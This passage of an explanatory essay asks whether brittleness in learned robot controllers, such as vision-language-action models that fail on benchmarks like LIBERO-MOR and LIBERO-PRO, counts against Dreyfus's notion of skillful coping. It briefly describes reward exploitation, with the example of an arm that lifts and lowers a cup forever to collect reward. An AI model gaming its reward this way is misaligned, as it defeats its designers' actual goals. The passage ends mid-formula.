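# Brittleness of Learned Robot Controllers as Evidence Against Skillful Coping

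## What are skillful coping, learned controllers and brittleness?

Skillful coping is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's name for fluent action that responds to what a situation calls for, without rules or deliberation. Examples include a carpenter hammering a nail and a commuter who drives home while thinking about dinner. Dreyfus took the idea from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and from the 1960s onward he drew on both to criticize artificial intelligence, which at the time mostly meant software that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. He argued that everyday skill does not consist in following rules, so such programs would not achieve it.

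Robots have since moved away from explicit rules. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from analytical controllers, which engineers derive from equations, to neural networks that learn the whole path from sensing to movement. The resulting movements can look fluent, but many of these robots fail after changes that a person would barely notice, a weakness known as brittleness. This may show that the robots do not cope at all, or only that their skill is narrow, meaning real competence within a limited range of conditions.

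### Skillful coping

Dreyfus's standard example is a tennis swing. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) describes a beginner who has to make an effort to watch the ball, hold the racket perpendicular to the court and hit squarely. For an expert on a good day, the swing feels different. The arm goes up and the racket comes round to the right angle, though the player may have no idea what that angle is. The player feels a tension, a sense that body, ball and running opponent are not yet in the right arrangement, and the swing relieves it. The player can tell whether things are getting better or worse but could not describe the best arrangement.

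Dreyfus is opposing the view of his Berkeley colleague John Searle. Searle holds that an agent acting intentionally must have a goal in mind, or at least one that could come to mind, and that this mental state causes the movement. Dreyfus accepts that a swing has conditions of success but denies that the player must represent them. Merleau-Ponty's analogy is a soap bubble, which becomes a sphere without any plan of one because each bit of film responds to the forces next to it.

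Dreyfus uses a model by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman to explain how someone could home in on a goal that nobody has specified. This needs explaining because in the children's game of hot and cold, for example, the player who gives the clues has to know where the object is. In Freeman's model, learning shapes a landscape of energy peaks and valleys in the brain. Perception puts brain activity at some point on the landscape, and the activity then runs downhill toward the nearest low point. The local slope gives the direction at every moment, so the system needs no picture of the destination. Whether or not Freeman is right about brains, his model at least shows how guidance without a represented goal could work.

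Skillful coping is not a reflex. For Dreyfus, an absorbed movement counts as the agent's own action only if the agent could stop at will and experiences the situation as drawing the movement out. An arm jerk caused by an electrode stimulating the brain doesn't qualify, because the agent can't stop it at will.

Skillful coping includes everyday activities as well as athletic ones. Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, list some of Dreyfus's everyday examples, such as brushing one's teeth and rolling over in bed. They also point out that Dreyfus accepted that people need to monitor themselves while learning a skill and when using a familiar one in difficult or strange circumstances. Heidegger had made a similar observation about tools. Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Skillful coping with and through technologies*, illustrates it with his own computer,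 which he does not notice as he writes until the operating system crashes.

### Maximal grip, the intentional arc and the five stages

This account relies mainly on two of Merleau-Ponty's terms. One of them, maximal grip, is the body's tendency to move toward a better hold on its situation, guided by a feeling of deviation from an optimum. For example, a gallery visitor steps back from a large painting and toward a small one without calculating the distance. Similarly, a hand closing on a cup shifts until the hold is secure.

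The intentional arc is the feedback loop by which past experience changes how situations look and what they call for. A player who has returned thousands of serves sees a serve as one to take early, without first recalling similar serves. When the player sees no clear response, or the response turns out badly, they learn to draw finer distinctions, which change how the next serve looks. The arc develops over years of practice, whereas grip operates within a single swing.

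Scholars of Merleau-Ponty dispute both readings. *Merleau-Ponty and Embodied Cognitive Science* objects that "feedback loop" is Dreyfus's own translation, and that it turns a philosophical question about what makes experience possible into a psychological one. *The Phenomenology of Rheumatology* (2020), which works from narratives of disability, rejects the idea of maximal grip and treats grip as an effort to compensate for uncertainty and lack of mastery. The first objection mostly doesn't affect the comparison with robots, since we can judge a robot by Dreyfus's account even if that account misreads Merleau-Ponty. The second is more relevant. If a body grips because its hold is insecure, then we can learn at least as much about skill from recovery from a bad position as from a smooth performance.

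Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described the growth of skill in five stages. Stuart Dreyfus (2004) uses driving to illustrate them in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*. The novice changes gear when the speedometer reaches a set number, and the advanced beginner also listens to the engine. On a curved freeway off-ramp, the competent driver picks out what matters, works out whether the car is going too fast and then chooses what to do. The proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast but still has to decide how to slow down, while the expert eases off the accelerator without deliberating.

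*A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), the brothers' first version of the model, came out of research for the US Air Force. Its stages had slightly different names and ended in "mastery", a state of complete absorption in the task. The evidence was largely performers' descriptions of how a task had come to look to them, including an ethnographer's account of learning to improvise jazz and interviews with pilots. The brothers defended this choice by arguing that artificial laboratory tasks strip out the familiarity on which skill depends. A robot arm can't give comparable descriptions, so its behavior is the main evidence about what it can do.

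### What a policy is

Imagine a robot arm at a bench, with a camera above it and an instruction to put a cup on a shelf. Its controller is a policy, a function from what the robot senses to what it does next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics*, write this as

a_t = π(o_t, l)

where o_t is the camera's image at time t, l is the instruction, a_t is the action and π is the policy. Many policies also take in the angles of the arm's own joints. The action might be a command to move the gripper two centimeters forward and one up while keeping it closed. Designers can define actions as positions of the gripper or of the individual joints, and as absolute targets or small increments. Often π yields a probability for each possible action instead of a single answer, which is useful when the arm could pass an obstacle equally well on either side.

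The arm carries out the command, the camera takes a new picture, and the policy runs again. Putting a cup on a shelf can take hundreds of these cycles, although many current policies produce a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, each time they run. Each action affects the next picture, so the policy's inputs depend partly on its own earlier actions, unlike those of a program that sorts photographs.

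An older approach makes the task explicit. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to carry a book from a table to a sofa. Engineers describe the scene in statements that are true or false, such as "the robot is holding the book", and list what must be true before each action and what will be true after it. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, and a person can read and check the plan. A learned policy needs no such list. It is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these values but not the camera, the arm or the layout of the network.

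Dreyfus observed that in a trained network of this kind, experience survives as altered connection strengths, so the past shapes the present response without any stored memory to look up. He took this to be a structural feature of the intentional arc, though he doubted that a network would see the same similarities between things as people do. He also conceded that the low points in Freeman's landscape are representations in a very weak sense, because they carry past experience into action. A network's parameters do that too, so a robot does not fail to cope skillfully merely because it records what it has learned.

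### Behavior cloning, reinforcement learning and vision-language-action models

In behavior cloning, engineers train a policy to reproduce the actions recorded in demonstrations. Someone steers the arm by remote control through many placements of the cup, and a computer stores each picture together with the command that the person gave at that moment. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to make the recorded commands as probable as possible:

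maximize over θ: Σ log π_θ(a_t | o_t, l)

The sum runs over every recorded moment. If the operator moved left at a certain point, training makes "left" a little more probable for pictures like that one. The formula measures only agreement with the operator, not whether the cup reaches the shelf. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source software library for robot learning, lists two advantages of this method: nobody has to design a reward, and the robot performs fewer risky experiments. But the method requires human labor. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that RT-1, an influential robot policy from Google, required 17 months and 13 robots to collect roughly 130,000 demonstrations.

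Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a score. The designer writes a reward, a number that the robot receives at each step, and the policy improves by trial and error so as to maximize the expected total:

E[Σ γ^t r_t]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the arm were rewarded only for putting the cup on the shelf, it would have almost nothing to learn from at first, because random movements would hardly ever succeed. Designers therefore often add intermediate rewards. *Seeing the Bigger Picture* (2025), a study of mobile robots that handle objects, rewards subgoals such as reaching, grasping and placing. After each batch of attempts, training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable, and the cup affects this process only through the reward the designer has assigned to it.

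Early attempts would break many cups, so much of this training takes place in simulation. He and Xu cite a 2022 study that trained a walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal using thousands of simulated robots in parallel. Training for flat ground took under four minutes. The simulator never matches the world exactly, because real motors lag and real surfaces slip in ways that its equations don't capture. Engineers call this difference the simulation-to-reality gap. One common remedy is domain randomization, which deliberately varies the simulation. The arm would practice with heavy and light cups, under bright and dim lamps, in the hope that the real cup falls within the range.

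A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) require that a VLA generate the control commands directly, which excludes systems where a language model only picks from ready-made skills. Most VLAs start from a network already trained on images and text from the internet, which engineers then adapt with robot demonstrations. The network can learn what cups look like and what "shelf" means from the internet data, and it learns the movements from the demonstrations. Some VLAs send up to 50 commands a second.

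A VLA is thus a kind of model and has no learning method of its own. Engineers usually adapt it by behavior cloning, and He and Xu describe a recent practice of adding reinforcement learning afterward. A VLA's weaknesses can come from either method or from the internet data used in pretraining.

### Brittleness

Brittleness is a large drop in performance after a change that leaves the task the same and that we would expect a competent agent to handle. Suppose a robot arm puts a cup on a shelf in 19 of 20 trials. Someone then bumps the camera, shifting it a few centimeters, and the arm succeeds in 5 of 20. The cup, the shelf and the instruction have not changed, and a person steering the arm by the same video feed would soon adjust.

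Researchers build the first half of this definition into their tests. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks and varies one property of the robot's setup at a time, such as the camera's mounting or the height of the table, while keeping the instruction, objects, starting state and test for success fixed. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies the same principle to 22 disturbances of vision, language, body sensing, action and surroundings. It records both the success rate under each disturbance and the change from undisturbed trials.

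Brittleness differs from low skill in that performance drops when conditions change. An arm that succeeds in 8 of 20 trials wherever the camera sits performs poorly, but it is not brittle with respect to the camera. Brittleness also differs from ordinary error. The arm in the example failed once in 20 trials before anyone moved the camera, and an occasional miss under familiar conditions is compatible with a high degree of skill.

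A drop in performance can reasonably be attributed to the policy if another controller could still do the task with the same hardware. A seized motor fails this test, since no policy could use it to lift a cup. Cui and colleagues also vary the actuation gain, which governs how far the arm moves for a given command. An arm that moves slightly less than it should is faulty in one sense, but a controller that responded to where the gripper had actually gone could correct for the shortfall, so failure in this case would count against the policy.

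The second half of the definition requires a judgment about which changes a competent agent would handle. Nobody would call a policy brittle for failing in a dark room when its only sensor is a camera, but it seems fair to expect it to handle the camera moving a few centimeters. Many cases lie in between, and the standard usually comes from what people can do, whose bodies and histories are very unlike those of a robot arm bolted to a bench.

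Four kinds of failure bear on the question. Distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and conditions of use, such as a moved camera or a cup of an unfamiliar color, that can lower performance. Compounding error is the growth of small mistakes as each one moves the gripper further from the positions in the training data. An adversarial perturbation is a small disturbance that someone finds by searching for ways to make the policy fail, such as a light push on the arm at the wrong moment. Reward exploitation is behavior that earns high reward without doing what the designer wanted, as when an arm rewarded for lifting a cup raises and lowers it indefinitely.

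Two of the four fit the definition of brittleness only loosely. Compounding error can begin with the policy's own mistake, without any outside change, and reward exploitation can appear under the training conditions themselves. Both still belong in the argument because each gives a reason to doubt that the policy was ever responding to the task.

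## Why might brittleness count against skillful coping?

When a robot arm fails because someone has bumped its camera, there are two possible explanations. The policy may have learned to find cups but failed to recognize them from the new angle. Or it may have learned only to find a pale patch in one part of the image, which happened to be a cup in every demonstration. The second explanation might be right, which is why brittleness is a worry for anyone who thinks robots cope skillfully. Dreyfus gave a general reason to expect that this explanation would often be right.

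### The similarity argument

Dreyfus observes that everything resembles everything else in indefinitely many ways. A cup on a bench resembles other cups, but also a bowl of the same color, a sponge at the same distance from the edge, and anything else photographed at the same time of day. People don't notice most of these resemblances. To generalize, a network has to treat new inputs like some of its training examples, but the examples alone don't determine which resemblances it should use.

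Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, compare this to intelligence test questions that ask for the next number in a sequence. After 1, 2, 4, most people would write 8, because each number is double the last, but 7 also fits if the gap grows by one each time. Similarly, when a network gives an unexpected answer, its designer can call this a failure to generalize, or can equally say that the network had a different definition of the type all along, which the new case has exposed. In the 2002 paper, Dreyfus adds that a network which doesn't respond to the similarities people respond to cannot learn their skills, and so will "fail to find its way about in our world".

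Two trained networks can give the same output for every training input and still disagree on a new one. The brothers thought this was a serious practical problem. A network has so many parameters that even tens of thousands of correct answers don't determine their values, and the result of training also depends on the starting values and on how the designer encodes the inputs. They complained that the success stories of the time came from researchers who trained many networks and publicized the one that did best on some extra test cases.

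Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* reports that researchers have concluded that deep neural networks are the best artificial model of how primates judge perceptual similarity. This is evidence against the claim that the similarities a network learns will be alien to us. But the best available model could still be a poor one, and a network that groups pictures the way a monkey does might not group situations by what a gripper should do in them.

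Symbolic AI faced an earlier problem related to the similarity problem. Programmers tried to supply common sense through "frames", data structures that list the usual facts about a type of situation. In 2007, Dreyfus recalled his objection that a program would need to recognize the situation to pick the right frame, which would take another frame, and so on. A learned policy avoids this regress because nobody has to list the relevant facts, but what it treats as relevant then depends on the similarities that training happened to produce.

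### Three bodily constraints on generalization

People face the same countless resemblances but mostly agree about what a cup is, so something must narrow their options. Dreyfus thinks the human body does this in three ways.

- **Brain structure.** The brain's architecture limits the possible responses to an input. Dreyfus mentions the perceptual constancies that Gestalt psychologists studied. For example, a cup doesn't seem to shrink as we back away from it.
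- **The order in which a body meets things.** An agent with arms will notice things within reach early and often. The ways of reaching and gripping them then become an obvious source of shared similarities.
- **What counts as satisfaction.** Situations count as similar if responding to them in the same way moves the agent toward satisfaction. A thirsty person groups mugs with glasses, whatever their shape.

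Dreyfus also denies that perceivers match what they see against stored examples. When a box hides half of a cup, we see the cup directly as a cup that is partly hidden, and we already know what would count as a better view. This is the same sense of deviation from a norm that guides maximal grip.

A network without a body has no up or down, no front or back, no direction in which it moves more easily, and no feelings about success or failure. Dreyfus therefore thought it overwhelmingly likely that such a network would miss the similarities that people notice.

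A robot arm is better placed than the networks Dreyfus had in mind, since it has a definite reach and can grip a cup in only so many ways. Still, its body may have little influence on what it learns. In behavior cloning, the people collecting demonstrations decide which situations appear in the training data and how often. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also gets much of its sense of similarity from internet images and text, which people produced for human purposes. But the robot might acquire a human sense of similarity from this data without having a human body, and Dreyfus's three constraints don't rule that out.

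Satisfaction is harder to build into a controller. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between an agent's ability to evaluate its own behavior and the source of the standards it uses. A system that learns from labeled examples, as in behavior cloning, neither evaluates its own behavior nor has its own standards. A conventional feedback controller continually measures its distance from a target, but engineers choose the target. A reinforcement learning agent goes further by judging a whole course of action by its results, including delayed ones. The designer still writes the reward, though, whereas an organism's standards come from its need to keep itself alive. Some researchers have built agents that reward themselves for learning to predict or control their surroundings, but Rafiee and Sutton think that no artificial agent is yet fully autonomous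 in the way an organism is.

Still, Dreyfus did not think neural networks were inherently incapable of coping. He saw a likeness between their altered connections and the intentional arc. He also pointed out that in more brainlike networks the internal units are already active when an input arrives, so the response depends on what came before as well as on the input. He compared this prior activity to the expectations and perspective that an expert brings to a situation, and he called such networks a "perfect candidate" for the neural basis of the intentional arc. He also expected reinforcement learning to make networks less dependent on examples supplied by people. Given these concessions, the case against a particular robot has to rest largely on how it generalizes.

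### The tank story

Dreyfus and Dreyfus illustrate the similarity argument with a story about the US Army. In the early days of neural networks, the Army supposedly trained one to spot tanks among trees, using photographs of a wood with and without tanks. The network learned to sort these photographs, and it also sorted others from the same two sets that the researchers had held back from training. But when the researchers took new pictures in the same wood, the network failed completely. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

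This probably never happened. The brothers called it a "legend", but Jeff Kaufman notes in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he told the story in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, also from 1992. Neither version cites a source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of retellings, which disagree about the decade, whose tanks they were, whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud, and whether the weather was involved at all. In one version, the lab had developed two rolls of film differently.

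The tank story may be partly based on real events. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered attending a talk on tank detection at about that time and suggesting that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* conjectures that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work, and that people who repeated Fredkin's suggestion turned it into a finding.

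Modern image networks are unlikely to make this exact mistake, because engineers routinely vary the brightness of training images and start from networks already trained on a wide range of pictures. Milder versions of the problem do occur. The same page cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, who trained a classifier (not a neural network) to recognize cars in one collection of images. Its accuracy was 57% on that collection but 36% on another, because it had learned features of the collection as well as features of cars.

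The tank story therefore serves as an illustration rather than evidence, and Dreyfus's argument doesn't depend on it. It illustrates well why an ordinary test can mislead. The held-back photographs came from the same two days as the training photographs, so a shadow detector would have done just as well on them as a tank detector. Distinguishing the two detectors would have required photographs in which the shadows no longer indicated whether a tank was present. Moving the camera above a robot arm provides a similar test, because the cup no longer appears in its usual place in the image.

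### The argument in two forms

The simplest way to get from brittleness to a lack of coping is a deductive argument:

1. An agent copes skillfully only if it responds flexibly to what its situation calls for.
2. A brittle system does not respond flexibly to what its situation calls for.
3. Many learned robot controllers are brittle.
4. Therefore, many learned robot controllers do not cope skillfully.

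The conclusion follows if "flexibly" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2, but it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true. If it means handling every change that we would expect a competent agent to handle, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 1 looks too strict. A fine tennis player might struggle on an unfamiliar surface, and Dreyfus himself allowed that people fall back on deliberation in strange circumstances. If it means adjusting to a reasonable range of changes, premise 1 is plausible but premise 2 is not, since an arm that fails when the camera moves may still adapt to hundreds of cup positions. A defender of the deductive argument needs to say how wide a range coping requires, and to justify the answer without just pointing to whatever robots can't yet do.

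In *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, Martin and Williams (2025) read Dreyfus's critique of early AI as a diagnosis rather than an argument of this kind. He documented a pattern of early successes leading to confident predictions that then failed, and he explained it by saying that the programs worked by counting out possibilities, while people rely on something else. This could be the best available explanation without proving that machines would never succeed.

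Martin and Williams also find a gap in Dreyfus's treatment of chess. Dreyfus thought that a program could not in practice search every possible game, that there was no known mathematical shortcut, and that rules of thumb would not capture what experts know. But Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also consulted 700,000 stored grandmaster games, so it could use expert judgment that nobody had turned into rules. Behavior cloning uses recorded movements in much the same way. When a robot arm fails after the camera moves, a lack of coping might explain the failure, but so might a set of demonstrations that all used one camera position. We need to compare these explanations before drawing a conclusion.

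An evidential argument makes room for that comparison:

1. Brittleness counts against coping only so far as it is likelier in a robot that does not cope than in one that does.
2. The brittleness that researchers observe is likelier in a robot that does not cope.
3. Therefore, observing it lowers the probability that the robot copes, by an amount that depends on how much likelier it is.

Let B stand for the observed brittleness and C for the hypothesis that the robot copes. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio:

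LR = P(B | not C) / P(B | C)

By Bayes' theorem, we get the new odds against coping by multiplying the earlier odds by a ratio: the probability of the failure if the controller lacks skillful coping, divided by its probability if the controller has it. If the ratio were 1, the odds would stay the same, and the failure would not be evidence either way.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we start with even odds that a certain arm copes, and we expect 90% of robots that don't cope and 30% of robots that do to fail a moved-camera test. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so if the arm fails, the odds become 3 to 1 against coping and the probability that it copes falls from 50% to 25%. If we then learn that skilled agents fail comparable tests much more often than we had assumed, and raise the 30% to 75%, the ratio drops to 1.2 and the same failure lowers the probability only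 to about 45%.

If failing the test counts against coping, passing it must count in favor. On the original numbers, 70% of coping robots would pass but only 10% of the others, so a pass would raise the probability that a robot is coping from 50% to about 88%. A critic who would dismiss every pass as mimicry therefore can't consistently treat a failure as evidence against coping.

We also can't simply multiply the ratios for a long list of failures. If the arm fails with a moved camera and again with a raised table, two ratios of 3 would give odds of 9 to 1 against coping. But that calculation assumes the failures are independent once we know whether the robot copes. Both might happen because the controller relies on fixed positions in the image, in which case the second failure adds little evidence.

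The evidence from robots and people bears on different premises of the deductive argument. Tests that change the camera, lighting or objects bear on premise 3, that many controllers are brittle. Compounding error bears on premise 2, which links brittleness to inflexibility, because a policy that can't recover from its own small errors seems inflexible even when its surroundings haven't changed.

Adversarial perturbations and reward exploitation bear mainly on premise 2 of the evidential argument, that these failures are more likely without coping. A thorough enough search might find a disturbance that defeats any agent, however skilled, in which case P(B | C), the probability of such failures given coping, would be high. Reward exploitation looks more damaging because it suggests that the robot doesn't share our measure of success, the third of Dreyfus's bodily constraints.

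The failures of human experts provide the best available estimate of P(B | C). They also test the deductive argument's premise about what coping requires, because if experts break down after small changes, coping can't require handling every such change. The likelihood ratio also depends on how we describe the failure. It might be modest for "fails when the camera moves" but much larger for "fails when the camera moves and carries on as if nothing had happened". Comparing how robots and experts fail could therefore matter more than comparing how often they fail.

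### Recent reassessments of Dreyfus

Philosophers and computer scientists who have revisited Dreyfus's critique mostly agree that his objection to explicit rules does not apply to learning systems, but they disagree about how much we can learn about the rest of the critique from a machine's performance.

*The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri 2026) gives performance the smallest role. Shakeri grants that Dreyfus was too pessimistic about the engineering, and that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can pick out relevant context without rules. On Shakeri's account, they still lack what Heidegger called Care, the condition of a being for whom things matter. A model can put 60% on one interpretation and 40% on another, but it cannot recognize that a situation calls for commitment instead of a probability. Shakeri would ask what a machine is doing when it performs a task, instead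 of whether it can perform the task. If a machine could perform perfectly and still lack Care, then brittleness adds little to this argument, and robustness would do little to weaken it.

Schuering and Schmid (2024), in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, similarly conclude that systems combining neural networks with explicit rules have come closer to disproving Dreyfus but have not yet done so. For example, a self-driving car that hits a pole to avoid a person appears to reason ethically, but they attribute the choice to what its programmers built in. They therefore discount a success because of how the machine achieved it, which is reasonable only if the mechanism is itself evidence. Their examples concern common sense and ethics, so they bear only indirectly on bodily skill.

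*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues that hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce confident falsehoods, is the structural result of lacking the kind of world that Heidegger described. Like the argument from brittleness, this is an argument from failure, and it needs the same check. People also assert falsehoods with confidence, so the argument depends on whether the models' errors are of a kind that a being with a world would rarely make.

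Chalita and Sedzielarz (2023) are more hopeful. In *Beyond the frame problem*, they review two published AI projects and argue that both avoid the problem of determining relevance and fit Heidegger's outlook. David Chapman, a former AI researcher at MIT, took a middle position in a 2016 Nautilus interview, *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance*. He credited Dreyfus with foreseeing the failure of AI based on logical planning and found deep learning more flexible, but observed that it made no use of the bodily and social resources on which human learning depends. Robots that learn from human demonstrations have since begun to use some of these resources.

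Rafiee and Sutton come closest to a prediction about brittleness. They borrow an example of a system that has learned to predict the sequence of green, yellow and red traffic lights. If the light breaks, the system has learned nothing else it can use, whereas an agent that understood traffic lights through acting on them could press the crossing button or look for the fault. They consider this a difference in kind, not in accuracy. In their view, reinforcement learning moves partly toward this kind of understanding because the agent gathers its own experience by acting, but designers usually treat perception as a step before action and the body as an implementation detail. Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge that they have not turned these ideas into tests, and they leave open which benchmarks would distinguish skillful engagement from the reproduction of patterns.

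## How do learned controllers perform when conditions change?

Learned controllers usually do worse when conditions change, and some fail almost completely. How much worse depends on the change, the controller and the training data. Most of the evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulation, where engineers can run thousands of trials and alter one thing at a time. Fewer results come from real robots, but some are more encouraging.

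### What can change

To state exactly how conditions of use can differ from those of training, consider one cycle of control. The arm receives a picture o, readings q from its own joints and an instruction l. The policy produces an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. Let D be the joint probability distribution of all five. There is a distribution shift when

D_train(o, q, l, a, s′) ≠ D_use(o, q, l, a, s′)

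Bumping the camera changes o, and a worn joint sensor that reports the wrong angle changes q. Rewording "put the cup on the shelf" as "place the mug on the ledge" changes l. A heavier cup or a delay in commands reaching the motors changes the physics, so the same action leads to a different s′. In the first three cases, the arm and the cup may be where they would have been anyway, and only the policy's information is different. When the physics changes, the policy has to adjust because its actions no longer have their usual effect.

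D_use also depends on the policy itself, so compounding error can produce a shift even if nothing outside the robot has changed.

### LIBERO-MOR

Most of the simulated tests build on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

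*LIBERO-MOR* tests seven publicly available VLAs on 40 LIBERO tasks. Each model attempts every task five times under normal conditions and five times under each of 22 disturbances at each of three strengths, for a total of 93,800 trials.

| Model | Success, normal conditions | Success, disturbed | Share of success retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
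| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA look equally good under normal conditions, but AVA-VLA loses almost eight points more when disturbed.

One disturbance, much like the bumped camera, shifts the viewpoint by up to 5 centimeters and 15 degrees. At that strength, π0.5 succeeded in 31.5% of trials and TBD-VLA in 49.5%. The most damaging disturbance on average was a patch covering 10%, 20% or 40% of the image, which cut the models' success rates to about a third of normal. Errors in the gripper's reported position were almost as harmful.

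Some models decline gradually as a disturbance gets stronger, and others collapse. Under motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT retained 60.5% of its normal success when the blur was mild, 28.6% when it was medium and 2.2% when it was strong. π0.5 declined similarly, to 0.5%. UniVLA succeeded in only 4% of trials even under the mildest blur, while TBD-VLA retained about 68% of its normal success at every strength.

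The distractor-instruction test adds one, two or three irrelevant clauses to the original instruction. Adding a single clause cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5% and AVA-VLA's to 1.5%, while the other five models retained 60% to 73% of their normal success. Because only two of the seven models failed almost completely, the result suggests a defect in how those two process text more than a general limit of learned control.

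Irrelevant objects in the scene affected the models least, with the models retaining 78% of their success on average. They retained about 70% when the simulator dropped up to a fifth of their commands, or when it changed the weight and friction of objects by up to a factor of two. Late commands were harder for every model, and with the longest delay the models retained between 16% and 45%.

Something other than the disturbances may account for part of the drop in these figures, however. Each of the 22 disturbances lowered π0.5's success rate by at least 21 points even at its mildest, including image compression so light that a person would struggle to see it. Adding one irrelevant object lowered the success rate to 75.5%, but adding five lowered it only to 93%. *LIBERO-MOR* does not explain this. Comparisons between different strengths of the same disturbance, such as the collapse under increasing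 blur, are therefore more reliable than the overall drop from normal conditions.

### Ignored instructions and remembered positions

Two earlier studies give a better idea of what the models have learned. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and variants under seven kinds of change. The two most harmful were a new camera position and a new starting pose for the arm. The success rate of π0, a predecessor of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a moved camera and to 6.6% with a changed starting pose. Some of the camera changes were much larger than a bump would cause, moving the camera up to twice as far away or far around the scene. The failures with a changed starting pose are harder to excuse, since the arm can reach the same cup from either pose.

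Most models handled new backgrounds and lighting better, partly because many have a second camera on the wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three such models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. When the main camera moved, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT was 59.7% with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. Some of the models' apparent robustness therefore comes from a wrist camera that these tests don't disturb.

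Rewording the instruction also seemed to do little harm, so Fei and colleagues tried removing it. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on a set of tasks that involve putting a named object in a basket. They then changed the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell nearly to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object. The model had apparently learned which movement goes with which scene and made little use of the instruction.

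This is hard to reconcile with *LIBERO-MOR*, where one irrelevant clause ruined OpenVLA-OFT's performance. Unfamiliar text might disrupt a policy that gets little information from familiar text. But Fei and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the instructions, and rewording as a whole lowered OpenVLA-OFT's performance by only about 16 points. The results may differ because of the exact format of the text or the trained version of the model each team used.

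In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found more direct signs of memorization. They told a robot to put the salad dressing in the basket, but replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup. The arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with a string of random letters barely changed the movement.

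Zhou and colleagues also moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero success once the displacement passed 0.2 of the simulator's units, and π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. The arm often went to the target's old location. In another test, the model could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove, but failed when a single instruction combined the two tasks.

The robots' reaching for a missing bottle supports the explanation that the policy in the bumped-camera failure had never really learned to find cups. A policy that looked for the bottle and failed to find it would presumably search or hesitate. The demonstrations could also explain the reaching, because they never included an impossible instruction and so gave the robots no example of declining one. But they can't explain the failure with the displaced target in the same way, because the task was still possible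 and the bottle was in view.

### Noise in the actions

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested 17 kinds of disturbance to the model's output as well as its inputs, including random noise in the commands, a constant bias and sudden spikes. They concluded that the model was most vulnerable to disturbances in its actions. Noise equal to 2.5% of the permitted range reduced π0's success rate from 96% to 52.4%, and at 5% π0 failed completely.

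*LIBERO-MOR* does not support that ranking. Its models retained 61% of their success on average under action disturbances, more than under disturbances of vision, language or body signals. The results disagree partly because there is no common scale for disturbances. There is no obvious way to equate a 5% error in a motor command with 5% noise in a photograph, so which channel appears most fragile depends on how strong the experimenters make each disturbance.

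Guo and colleagues also tried to make π0 more robust. Plain domain randomization, which here meant training on randomly chosen input disturbances, did not help on average. Success across the 17 disturbances was 61.8% with it and 62.6% without it. This training more than doubled success when the image had dead pixels, but made the model worse at handling confusing instructions.

Their own method has two parts. It trains the model to give the same action when a change to the input leaves the task the same, concentrating on whichever change is currently doing the most harm. It also trains against the most damaging small errors in the action. The quantity that training minimizes is

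L_normal + λ_in · L_changed inputs + λ_out · L_worst action errors

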